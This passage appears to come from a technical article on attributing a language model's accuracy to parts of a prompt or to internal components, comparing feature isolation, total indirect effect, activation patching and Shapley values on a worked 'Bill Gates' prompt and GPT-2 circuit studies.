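The pair's score is 1 whether the sentences duplicate each other, contribute separately or depend on each other. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the pair's score with the single scores, which is what the dividend does. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, give this as their reason for using dividends to score groups of pixels in image classifiers. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on software for Shapley-based scores, likewise separates values for groups from interaction indices, whose sign distinguishes synergy from redundancy. ArchAttribute is a value for groups, so its sign does not make that distinction.

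Every pair of sentences in the Bill Gates prompt scores 1.000, as does the full set, so nobody could use these scores alone to tell that the sentences overlap or to rank one pair above another. The scores for the pairs of phrases differ slightly (0.895, 0.987 and 0.987), but they don't show the overlap either.

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tests isolation scores as a measure of interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small neural networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they could be confident which symbols had to interact. In one language, every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket. They checked how highly each method ranked the matching pairs, on a scale where 1 means always first and random scores average about 0.5. Across the same four baselines, isolation got between 0.25 and 0.55, while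 removing the pair from the full string got between 0.68 and 1.00.

Isolation succeeded in one case, a simpler language in which the first two symbols of a string must be identical. When the baseline strings broke this rule, isolation ranked that pair first every time. This makes sense because restoring the two original symbols always repairs such a string. With valid baseline strings, there was nothing to repair, and the result was 0.24.

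Group scores are more useful for shortening a prompt. #1 alone scores 1.000, and so do #2 and #3 together, so the experimenter could keep either selection without losing any of the 77 answers.

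## Total indirect effect, or removing each part from the full prompt

The total indirect effect (TIE) of a part is the accuracy that the full prompt loses when the experimenter removes that part and keeps everything else:

TIE(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Machine learning researchers usually call this leave-one-out. A positive score means that removing the part lowers accuracy with the rest of the prompt in place, a score of 0 means that accuracy stays the same, and a negative score means that accuracy rises. TIE takes *n* + 1 measurements for *n* parts, as many as feature isolation.

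The baseline accuracy cancels in the subtraction, so a part's TIE does not depend on which other parts the experimenter treats as fixed text. In the AND prompt, for example, the TIE of "Gold members get 15% off" is 1 whether or not "Anna is a gold member" is fixed, but its isolation score changes.

TIE gives every dividend that involves *i* a weight of 1, because *v*(*N*) includes all the dividends and *v*(*N* without *i*) includes only those that don't involve *i*.

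If we add up the TIE scores of all the parts, a subset with *t* members contributes its dividend *t* times, although the total effect includes it only once. So

sum of TIE scores − total effect = Σ (*t* − 1) *d*(*T*)

where the sum runs over all subsets *T* with two or more parts. This is +1 for the AND prompt, whose two sentences score 1 each, and −1 for the OR prompt, whose two sentences score 0 each. For the three Bill Gates sentences it is −2.116 + 2 × 0.558 = −1.000, which means that their scores add up to 0.

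### An effect defined for one mediator at a time

TIE comes from epidemiology. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) wanted to separate the direct effects of an exposure from those that pass through an intermediate variable. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* gives an example. Smoking may widen the venules (small veins), and wide venules may raise the risk of a stroke, but smoking can also raise the risk in other ways.

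PIE and TIE both measure the effect of smoking that passes through the venules. PIE is how much a non-smoker's risk would rise if their venules were as wide as smoking would have made them. TIE is how much a smoker's risk would fall if their venules had stayed as narrow as a non-smoker's. If wide venules were dangerous only to people who smoke, PIE would be 0 and TIE would be positive.

Nobody can run either experiment on a patient. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person spends time both exposed and unexposed, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Prompts are much easier to study in this respect, because the experimenter controls every part and can delete any one of them.

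VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often take to be the indirect effect, TIE, is the sum of PIE and a mediated interaction. De Stavola's (2014) lecture slides, *Multiple Mediators*, show that the total effect can therefore be split in two ways, either into the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect or into the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. The interaction is counted in the indirect effect in the first split and in the direct effect in the second.

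*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie that has the same structure as the AND prompt. A drug activates proteins, and the two fight the disease only in combination. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are therefore both 0, even though the treatment works. TIE assigns the whole benefit to the proteins, because a patient who takes the drug but whose proteins stay inactive gets no better.

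With one mediator, then, the TIE and the effect of everything else add up to the total effect. The same is true of a single sentence in a prompt if we treat the rest of the prompt as everything else. For sentence #1, the total effect of 1.000 is the gain from #2 and #3 together (1.000) plus the TIE of #1 (0.000). The mismatch appears only when we add up the TIEs of all the sentences, because each TIE includes the whole interaction between its sentence and the others.

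### One name for two quantities

The literature on mediation uses "natural indirect effect" for both PIE and TIE. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland coined the terms "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", and Judea Pearl later adopted the same definitions but called both effects "natural". This is right about the direct effect, but the natural indirect effect Pearl introduced in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) is the pure one. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, gives his formula, in which the treatment stays at its baseline value while the mediator changes.

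Many later authors nevertheless use Pearl's term, "natural indirect effect", for the total version. The study of smoking and strokes, for example, uses it for PIE and the mediated interaction combined. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". When a paper says only "natural indirect effect", readers have to check the formula. The quantity is PIE if the comparison starts from the baseline, and TIE if it starts from the full treatment or the full prompt.

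### The argument that TIE is uninformative

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld compute TIE for the Bill Gates prompt and find that all three sentences score 0.000. They explain that TIE magnifies interaction effects because it gives every joint effect in full to each sentence involved and does not normalise the result. They reject TIE as "entirely uninformative", and Jiang adds in a thesis that methods from game theory are more suitable.

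The zeros themselves are correct. The dividends that involve #1 cancel, as in the earlier calculation, and so do those for the other two sentences:
- #2: 0.987 − 0.987 − 0.558 + 0.558 = 0.000
- #3: 0.571 − 0.571 − 0.558 + 0.558 = 0.000

Any two of the sentences work as well as all three, so no single sentence is necessary, and a score that measures necessity should be 0 for each of them.

TIE does credit every joint effect in full to each part involved, but this does not explain the zeros in the way the argument requires. TIE equals the measured loss of accuracy because it counts joint effects in full. With smaller weights, sentence #1 would receive a positive score even though removing it does not reduce accuracy. The word "magnifies" suits the AND prompt, whose scores add up to too much, but in the Bill Gates prompt the full weights make the effects cancel out.

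The conclusion is therefore too strong, but part of it is correct. TIE cannot rank these three sentences by contribution, because all three score 0. It also cannot distinguish a sentence that duplicates the others from one that the model does not use, which would also score 0.

Someone who wants to shorten the prompt can learn from the zeros that any one of the sentences can be removed. The zeros are also evidence of overlap. If the sentences had no joint effects, their TIE scores would add up to the total effect, 1.000. They add up to 0, so the sentences' effects must overlap.

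A TIE of zero for all three sentences does not mean that all three can be removed. TIE measures the effect of removing one sentence from the full prompt, and that removal can change the scores of the sentences that remain. After the removal of #1, the TIE of #2 rises from 0 to 1.000 − 0.571 = 0.429, or 33 questions, and that of #3 rises from 0 to 1.000 − 0.987 = 0.013, or one question. If the experimenter then removes #3 as well, #2 is the only sentence left and its TIE is 0.987. Anyone shortening a prompt this way therefore has to measure TIE again after each deletion.

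A zero from 77 questions also has limited precision. If the 77 were a random sample of similar questions, 77 correct answers without sentence #1 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.8%, at 95% confidence.

### The printed score of the verb phrase

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld also report TIE scores for the three phrases of sentence #1, and each is again 0.000. For the verb phrase, *is "l"*, this conflicts with their own accuracies, which give a TIE of 0.987 − 0.895 = 0.092.

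Counting questions gives the same result without rounding. The model answers 75 of the 76 questions with the whole sentence and 68 without the verb phrase, a loss of 7, and 7/76 is 0.092. Measured in questions, the four dividends that involve the verb phrase are 76, −47, −66 and 44, which also add up to 7.

The other columns of the table are consistent with these accuracies. For example, the same four dividends with Shapley weights give 0.450 for the verb phrase, which matches the printed value. So the error most likely affects only the one TIE entry, not the measurements. Jiang's thesis repeats the 0.000, and no correction appears to have been published by October 2026.

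The other two phrases do score 0.000, since accuracy stays at 0.987 when either one is removed. Even so, the model fails on one question when the sentence is complete, and it may fail on a different one when a phrase is missing.

The corrected value weakens the case against TIE. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld write that their observations about the phrases resemble those about the sentences, but TIE does separate the verb phrase from the other two phrases. The loss is small but probably not noise. Because the full sentence fails on only one question, removing the verb phrase must have turned either seven correct answers wrong and no wrong answers right, or eight correct answers wrong and one wrong answer right. If removal were equally likely to help or hurt, a sign test gives a probability of 0.016 for a split at least as uneven as seven to zero, and 0.039 for one at least as uneven as eight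 to one.

### Noising and denoising inside a model

Researchers who study the internals of language models use TIE much more than people who edit prompts do, usually under another name. Their main tool is activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it, and record the activations, the numbers that each component of the network passes on. They then repeat one of the runs, replacing a single component's activations with those from the other run.

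Noising runs the model on the clean prompt, gives one component its corrupted activations, and measures how much performance drops. TIE is similar because it removes one sentence from the full prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt, gives one component its clean activations, and measures how much performance recovers. Like PIE, it restores one part while the rest stays corrupted.

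Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two procedures measure different quantities. Let *Y* be the model's performance, and treat the model as having two parts, the component and everything that bypasses it. There are then four possible runs, and the interaction is

INT = *Y*(both clean) − *Y*(only the component clean) − *Y*(only the bypass clean) + *Y*(both corrupted)

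The interaction term, INT, is the dividend of a pair. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives PIE + INT, which is the total indirect effect (TIE). Vaidyanathan and colleagues call TIE the natural indirect effect and mention in a footnote that Pearl used that name for what they call PIE.

The bypass exists in every transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers forward unchanged. When the experimenter patches one component, the rest of the stream still comes from the original run, and later layers process the patched output and the rest of the stream together non-linearly.

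Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this matters for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They scored every head in a model by both methods, averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. They used exact patching rather than a faster approximation, so approximation error cannot explain the differences.

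In one task, indirect object identification, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". In another task, Greater-Than, a sentence says an event lasted from one year to another in the same century, and the model has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first.

| Task and model | Rank correlation of noising and denoising |
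|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swapped, GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced, GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced, GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The methods agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly the same. Examples are changing one word between singular and plural in subject-verb agreement, or swapping the two names in the indirect-object task. The two rankings have much less in common when the corrupted prompt replaces all the names with new ones and no name occurs twice.

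This pattern follows from the formula for the interaction, INT, which is the product of the change in the component's output, the average curvature of the later computation and the change in the bypass. INT is therefore small if either change is small or if the later computation is close to linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why noising and denoising gave almost the same scores in an earlier study of gender bias, which only swapped a pronoun such as "she" for "he".

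They also examined 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from computer programs to test interpretability methods. In 99 of them, INT was practically zero for every component and input. Such models are therefore poor evidence of how the two methods compare on networks trained on data.

Deleting a whole sentence from a prompt is a large change, so we should expect PIE and TIE to disagree there too. On the Bill Gates prompt, their rank correlation is undefined because all three TIE scores are the same.

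### Heads that each method misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked more closely at the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts, to find out which heads the methods disagree about. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to the circuit that performs the task, partly by disabling groups of heads together. Their labels provide a check that does not depend on single-head scores.

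Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Backup name movers do similar work, and some of them take over when the name movers fail. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass its position to the S-inhibition heads, which help the name movers copy the other name. Performance in the table below is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The ranks in brackets are out of 144.

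| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising (TIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L5H5 | detects the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | detects the repeated name | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
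| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |

Noising gives a head a low score if other heads can replace it. L9H9 has by far the largest effect alone, but corrupting it in a clean run has little effect, much as deleting sentence #1 has none. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described four of the backup heads as behaving like name movers. Denoising ranks these four between 4th and 12th, and noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. Keeping only the top heads by noising would probably exclude some of these four.

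Denoising fails in the opposite case. Nine heads help to detect the repeated name, and noising ranks all nine in its top 26. Denoising ranks only L5H5 that high and places the others as low as 139th. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads that would use its output still receive the rest of their input from a prompt in which no name is repeated. In this respect, the nine heads resemble the sentences of the AND prompt.

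However, a negative INT does not prove that a head is a backup for the name movers in particular, because INT measures how the head interacts with everything else at once. If a head does back up the name movers, disabling them should make that head more important. Disabling them hardly changed the noising scores of three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers. L10H2 was the clearest backup by this test. Its noising score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT was only −0.074.

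Disabling components in pairs shows how they interact. MLPs are the other main type of component in a transformer. In GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit, disabling the MLP in one early layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate losses. When only one MLP was disabled, the other partly compensated for it, so their individual TIE scores understate their combined effect.

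With larger groups, the effect can even reverse depending on which other components are active. Disabling the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is disabled. A leave-one-out score describes a part's effect in one context, so a part that scores high in the full model or prompt may not score high in a reduced one.

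Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not recommend removing INT from scores. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), which argued that medical researchers often treat mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance when it can provide important information. Mediated interaction is also informative for a prompt. TIE minus PIE is −1.000 for sentence #1, which fits Oh's label "redundant", and +1 for a sentence in the AND prompt, which fits the label "amplified".

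### Removing sets instead of single components

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, tries to repair noising. It starts from a well-known problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Leave-one-out gives Suzy a score of 0 because her throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke, yet most people would say that her throw was the cause.

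One remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw has an effect. In a language model, the experimenter corrupts one component and keeps selected later components at their clean values, so that they cannot respond to the damage. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the components held fixed "witnesses". Its method also corrupts components in sets, so that a head and its backup are sometimes corrupted together. The final score is an average over many choices of sets and witnesses.

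On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the backup name movers as a group scored 0.74 under ordinary noising and the primary name movers scored 0.14, the reverse of what their roles would suggest. With the new method, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

This correction is striking, but it concerns one circuit whose right answer was already known. Scoring every possible set of heads is impossible in a large model, so *Slaying the Hydra* also introduces JuntaLearner, an algorithm that learns which sets to test. The paper compares it with other methods on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three scores measure how much performance a model loses without the top-ranked heads, how much it keeps with only those heads, and how specific the damage is to the task. Each score gives more weight to small sets of heads, and higher is better.

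| Method | Loss when removed | Performance kept | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than ordinary noising. Its larger advantage in task specificity appeared only after it was tuned for each task, an opportunity noising did not have. Its main practical benefit was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact noising took up to 97. The last row matters most for the dispute over TIE, because a ranking that used only leave-one-out scores identified sets of heads almost as well as a method designed to correct its faults. That would be hard to explain if those scores carried no information.

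The gains also came more from training on sets of heads than from holding witnesses fixed. Training on sets that gradually shrank gave better estimated scores than training on single heads in all three models. Holding all the eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved task specificity but lowered the other two. The combined method had returned the name movers to the top of the ranking on GPT-2, so a more intuitive ranking of known heads does not guarantee better results when the experimenter removes them.

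Only half of this remedy applies to a prompt, the removal of sets of sentences, which is easy to do. Deleting one sentence does not change the others, and #2 and #3 make #1 unnecessary simply by being there, so there is nothing to hold in place with a witness. The model loses 33 of its 77 correct answers without #1 and #2, one without #1 and #3, and none without #2 and #3.

*Slaying the Hydra* includes a simple way to turn such losses into scores. For sets of a given size, a part's score is the average loss over the sets that include it minus the average loss over the sets that do not. For pairs of sentences, #1 scores (33 + 1)/2 − 0 = 17 questions, #2 scores (33 + 0)/2 − 1 = 15.5, and #3 scores (1 + 0)/2 − 33 = −32.5. The score for #3 is negative because removing a pair loses fewer questions on average when the pair includes #3, not because #3 does any harm. Only the order of these scores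 has a clear meaning. Feature isolation gives the same order, #1, #2, #3, which removing the sentences one at a time could not have produced.

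## The Shapley value, or dividing joint effects equally

Feature isolation measures a part's effect with no other parts present, and TIE measures it with all the others present. The Shapley value also uses prompts with only some of the other parts, by averaging the gain from adding the part over every order in which the experimenter could build up the prompt. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way for players to share what they earn together.

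### Adding the sentences in every order

The calculation starts at the baseline and puts the parts back one at a time. Each part gets credit for the rise in accuracy when it arrives. That rise depends on which parts are already there, so the experimenter repeats the calculation for every order and takes the average. Three sentences have six orders. For the Bill Gates prompt, the gains in correct answers are:

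| Order of arrival | Gain from #1 | Gain from #2 | Gain from #3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1, #2, #3 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| #1, #3, #2 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| #2, #1, #3 | 1 | 76 | 0 |
| #2, #3, #1 | 0 | 76 | 1 |
| #3, #1, #2 | 33 | 0 | 44 |
| #3, #2, #1 | 0 | 33 | 44 |
| Average | 31.3 | 30.8 | 14.8 |
| Average divided by 77 | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.193 |

Each order starts at the baseline and ends at the full prompt, so each row adds up to 77 and the three Shapley values add up to the total effect, 1.000.

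With many parts, it is easier to sum over subsets than over orders:

φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over all subsets of the other parts, and *s* is the number of parts in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* arrive before *i*. For sentence #1, the formula gives

1/3 × 1.000 + 1/6 × 0.013 + 1/6 × 0.429 + 1/3 × 0.000 = 0.407

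The four terms are the gains from adding #1 to the baseline, to #2, to #3 and to both.

When parts are added in random order, each part is equally likely to come in any place. Sentence #1 gains 1.000 in first place, 0.221 on average in second place and 0.000 in last place, and its Shapley value is the mean of these three numbers. Feature isolation uses only the gain in first place, and TIE uses only the gain in last place. If a prompt has two parts, the Shapley value is therefore halfway between the isolation score and TIE. With ten parts, those two scores together have only a fifth of the weight in the average.

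Splitting each dividend equally among its members leads to the same values. The earlier calculation for #1 gave 0.407 this way, and the other two sentences score:

- #2: 0.987 − 0.987/2 − 0.558/2 + 0.558/3 = 0.400
- #3: 0.571 − 0.571/2 − 0.558/2 + 0.558/3 = 0.193

The scores of #1 and #2 are close mainly because the two sentences have almost the same measured effects. Replacing one with the other changes accuracy by at most one question. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld instead attribute the close scores to the equal sharing of joint effects, but #3 also receives equal shares of its joint effects and scores less than half as much.

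The scores of the phrases in sentence #1 differ more. The noun phrase scores 0.206, the prepositional phrase 0.331 and the verb phrase 0.450. These scores add up to 0.987, the accuracy of the whole sentence.

### Why the AND and OR prompts score the same

In each of the three toy prompts, both sentences have a Shapley value of one half:

| Prompt | Gain in first place (isolation) | Gain in last place (TIE) | Shapley value |
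|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either sentence is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two customers: each sentence answers half of the questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND: the model needs both sentences | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value therefore cannot distinguish sentences that duplicate each other from sentences that depend on each other. Game theory explains why with the dual game, which assigns to each subset the accuracy that the full prompt loses without it:

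*v**(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *S*)

In the OR prompt, removing either sentence alone leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. So *v** is 0 for each sentence and 1 for the pair, like the accuracies of the AND prompt. Abe (2026) proves the general case in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, as a step in a longer argument. If any member of a group can pass a proposal alone, the dual is a vote that passes only when all members agree. In voting, the original game describes which coalitions can win, and the dual describes which can block everyone else.

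Duality swaps feature isolation and TIE. The isolation score of part *i* in the dual is *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*), which is its TIE in the original. Its TIE in the dual is *v**(*N*) − *v**(*N* without *i*), which simplifies to *v*(*i*), its isolation score in the original.

The Shapley value is the same whether parts are added to the prompt or taken out of it. Removing parts from the full prompt passes through the same prompts as adding them in the reverse order, and the average includes every order and its reverse. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) describes the equivalent fact for players who refuse to cooperate one after another. In the terms of *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), the Shapley value of the original game averages what a player adds to those before it in the order, and the Shapley value of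 the dual averages what it adds to those after it. The Banzhaf value is also the same for a game and its dual.

For the Bill Gates prompt, the dual looks like this, in correct answers out of 77:

| Sentences kept | Bill Gates prompt | Its dual |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 77 | 0 |
| #2 | 76 | 0 |
| #3 | 44 | 0 |
| #1 and #2 | 77 | 33 |
| #1 and #3 | 77 | 1 |
| #2 and #3 | 77 | 0 |
| all three | 77 | 77 |

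If a prompt had the accuracies in the right-hand column, the model would fail every question with #1 deleted and all but one with #2 deleted. In the Bill Gates prompt, the experimenter can delete any one sentence without lowering accuracy. Yet both prompts have Shapley values of 0.407, 0.400 and 0.193, so the experimenter can't tell from these values alone whether a deletion would lower accuracy.

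### What 0.407 measures

The Shapley value of sentence #1, 0.407, differs from its isolation score, its TIE, and the gain from adding #1 to any other version of the prompt.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make this objection more generally in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Each gain is the answer to a specific question, such as why the model does better with #1 and #2 than with #2 alone. They doubt that an average of all the gains is a sensible summary, because people usually care about some comparisons more than others.

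Their example is a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary, while either mutation could replace the other. If a beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature ranks first, but each mutation still gets credit even though the beetle would grow long wings without it. TIE gives 1 to temperature and 0 to each mutation, which fits Lipton's preference for necessary causes.

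A positive Shapley value is also a poor guide to what to change. Kumar and colleagues use a model with a single input, 2 − (*x* − 1)², and a person whose *x* is 1. The average input is 0, and this person's score for *x* is +2, but raising *x* would lower the output because it is already at its maximum. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists who used SHAP, a popular method and software package based on Shapley values. Many of them misunderstood the scores but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

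For this prompt, 0.407 is the probability that adding #1 turns the answer from wrong to right, with the question and the order of the sentences chosen at random. Adding a sentence never turns a right answer wrong here, so exactly one sentence makes the answer right for each question and order. The 77 questions and six orders make 462 cases, and #1 is that sentence in 188 of them, or 40.7%. Kurz and Napel study the same probability in voting, where a player is pivotal if their vote settles the result.

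They also show that the voters need not all vote yes. A sentence has the same probability of being the deciding one if the experimenter goes through the sentences in random order and tosses a coin to keep or delete each one permanently. The deciding sentence is the one whose coin toss settles whether the final answer will be right. This answers the objection that 0.407 means nothing, but few people who edit prompts want to know how often a sentence would be decisive in a random sequence of edits.

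### Equal shares are a convention

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, object to equal division itself. Their example is the function *X*₁ + 2·*X*₂·*X*₃, where all three inputs are 1 and their baseline values are 0. The output is 3. *X*₁ contributes 1 alone, and *X*₂ and *X*₃ contribute 2 jointly, which the Shapley value divides equally:

| Score | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
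| Feature isolation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| TIE | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

All three inputs get the same Shapley value, although changing *X*₂ or *X*₃ has twice the effect of changing *X*₁. Sivill and Flach accept that equal scores make sense as a division of the total, but argue that these scores misrepresent how the model behaves. Their method groups interacting inputs and gives each group one score, here 1 for *X*₁ and 2 for *X*₂ and *X*₃ together. This avoids an arbitrary split, but doesn't score the inputs within a group individually. On the Bill Gates prompt, it would put all three sentences in one group, as ArchDetect would.

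Kumar and colleagues make a related point about multiplying two inputs. If the inputs are 2 and 50 and both baselines are 0, the output is 100 and each input scores 50, despite their different sizes. Equal credit is a reasonable measure of the effect of their presence, because the output is 0 if either input is missing. It does not measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input.

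Equal shares are defensible because the measured accuracies provide no basis for any other split. A pair's dividend is a single number for the pair as a whole. Swapping the labels of the two sentences in the AND prompt leaves every accuracy unchanged, so an unequal split would need information from outside the measurements.

Sometimes such information exists. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average over only some of the orders, for example those that place causes before their effects. For a prompt, an obvious choice is the order in which the text appears. Using only the order #1, #2, #3 assigns all 77 correct answers to #1. The reverse order assigns 44 to #3, 33 to #2 and none to #1.

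Adding parts in a single fixed order favours early parts when they overlap and late parts when they depend on each other (synergy). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) illustrates synergy with the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where all inputs equal 1. Under a single order, the last variable receives the full credit of 1 and the other two receive 0, while the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. Averaging over all orders removes this bias, but it gives equal weight to orders that would never occur in practice.

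### When overlap lowers a score

Chang and colleagues argue that equal division undervalues parts whose work others can also do. They illustrate this with a function of eight inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0):

max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, 4*x*₄) + max(6*x*₅, 6*x*₆, 6*x*₇, 7*x*₈)

Input 8 adds 7 alone and input 4 adds 4, but input 4 has the higher Shapley value, 3.25 compared with 2.50. Input 8 is one of four inputs that can each supply the first 6 units of the second maximum, so it receives a quarter of those units plus the one unit that only it can supply. Input 4 receives a quarter of the 1 unit it shares with three other inputs, plus all of the remaining 3.

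Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, starts with a part's isolation score and adds its positive interactions with the other parts, weighted as in the Shapley value, but leaves out the negative ones. Inputs 8 and 4 then score 7 and 4. Each sentence still scores 0.5 in the AND prompt but scores 1 in the OR prompt, so the method distinguishes the two prompts.

The drawback is that the scores no longer have to add up to the total effect. In the Bill Gates prompt, no pair of sentences has a positive interaction, whether or not the third sentence is present. The method therefore gives the same scores as feature isolation, which add up to 2.558, more than the total effect. Chang and colleagues warn that dropping every negative interaction can misrepresent a variable's influence when a fall in the output is meaningful, as it can be in regression.

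A score of 0.407 is too low as a measure of what sentence #1 can do alone, but reasonable as its share of the credit for 77 correct answers that all three sentences could help to produce.

### Credit for irrelevant features

A more serious objection, from Huang and Marques-Silva, is that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports functions in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one scores 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no variables.

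An irrelevant feature can receive a nonzero score. Suppose a model answers 1 if *x*₁ or *x*₂ is 1, and the input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. The value of *x*₁ guarantees the answer, so *x*₂ is irrelevant. But SHAP, as these papers define it, represents a missing feature by averaging the model's output over that feature's possible values. With both features missing, the average is 3/4, and learning only that *x*₂ is 0 lowers it to 1/2. The Shapley values are 3/8 for *x*₁ and −1/8 for *x*₂.

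*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concluded that the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability is "fundamentally flawed", and suggested that the average includes sets of features that it should leave out. Later work in the same line objects instead to the function that assigns a value to each set of features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula and changes this function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise attributes the misleading results to the function and describes "corrected SHAP scores". This objection is much narrower than the one from 2023, because it leaves the division of joint effects intact. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper mainly about database queries, also responds to the criticism by proposing other measures derived from the Shapley value.

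Sundararajan and Najmi had already found evidence that the treatment of missing features matters. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it ignored seven of its ten variables. When they computed Shapley values by averaging over matching patients, those seven variables got non-zero scores. When they instead replaced missing values with those of a fixed baseline, all seven scored 0.

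If we call a sentence relevant when it belongs to a minimal subset that produces the right answer, the problem cannot arise in the Bill Gates prompt. Adding a sentence there never spoils a right answer, so a sentence outside all such subsets has no effect and scores 0 on that question. A sentence inside one must help in at least one order of adding the sentences, so it scores above 0. In prompts where extra text can ruin an answer, a relevant sentence may score 0 because its gains and losses can cancel.

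### Scoring every word of a question

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) applied Shapley values to prompts that ask a language model to act as a customer. The working paper dates from March 2024, but its current version tests newer open models. In one prompt, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model must answer "A" or "B". Mohammadi divided the text into 49 parts, mostly single words, and replaced missing words with underscores. The outcome was the log-odds of "A", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "B", so positive scores favour "A".

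For a model called Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the total credit, with scores summed by absolute value. The largest score was for the "B." at the end of the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B."

| Part | Added alone | Shapley value | Effect in the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
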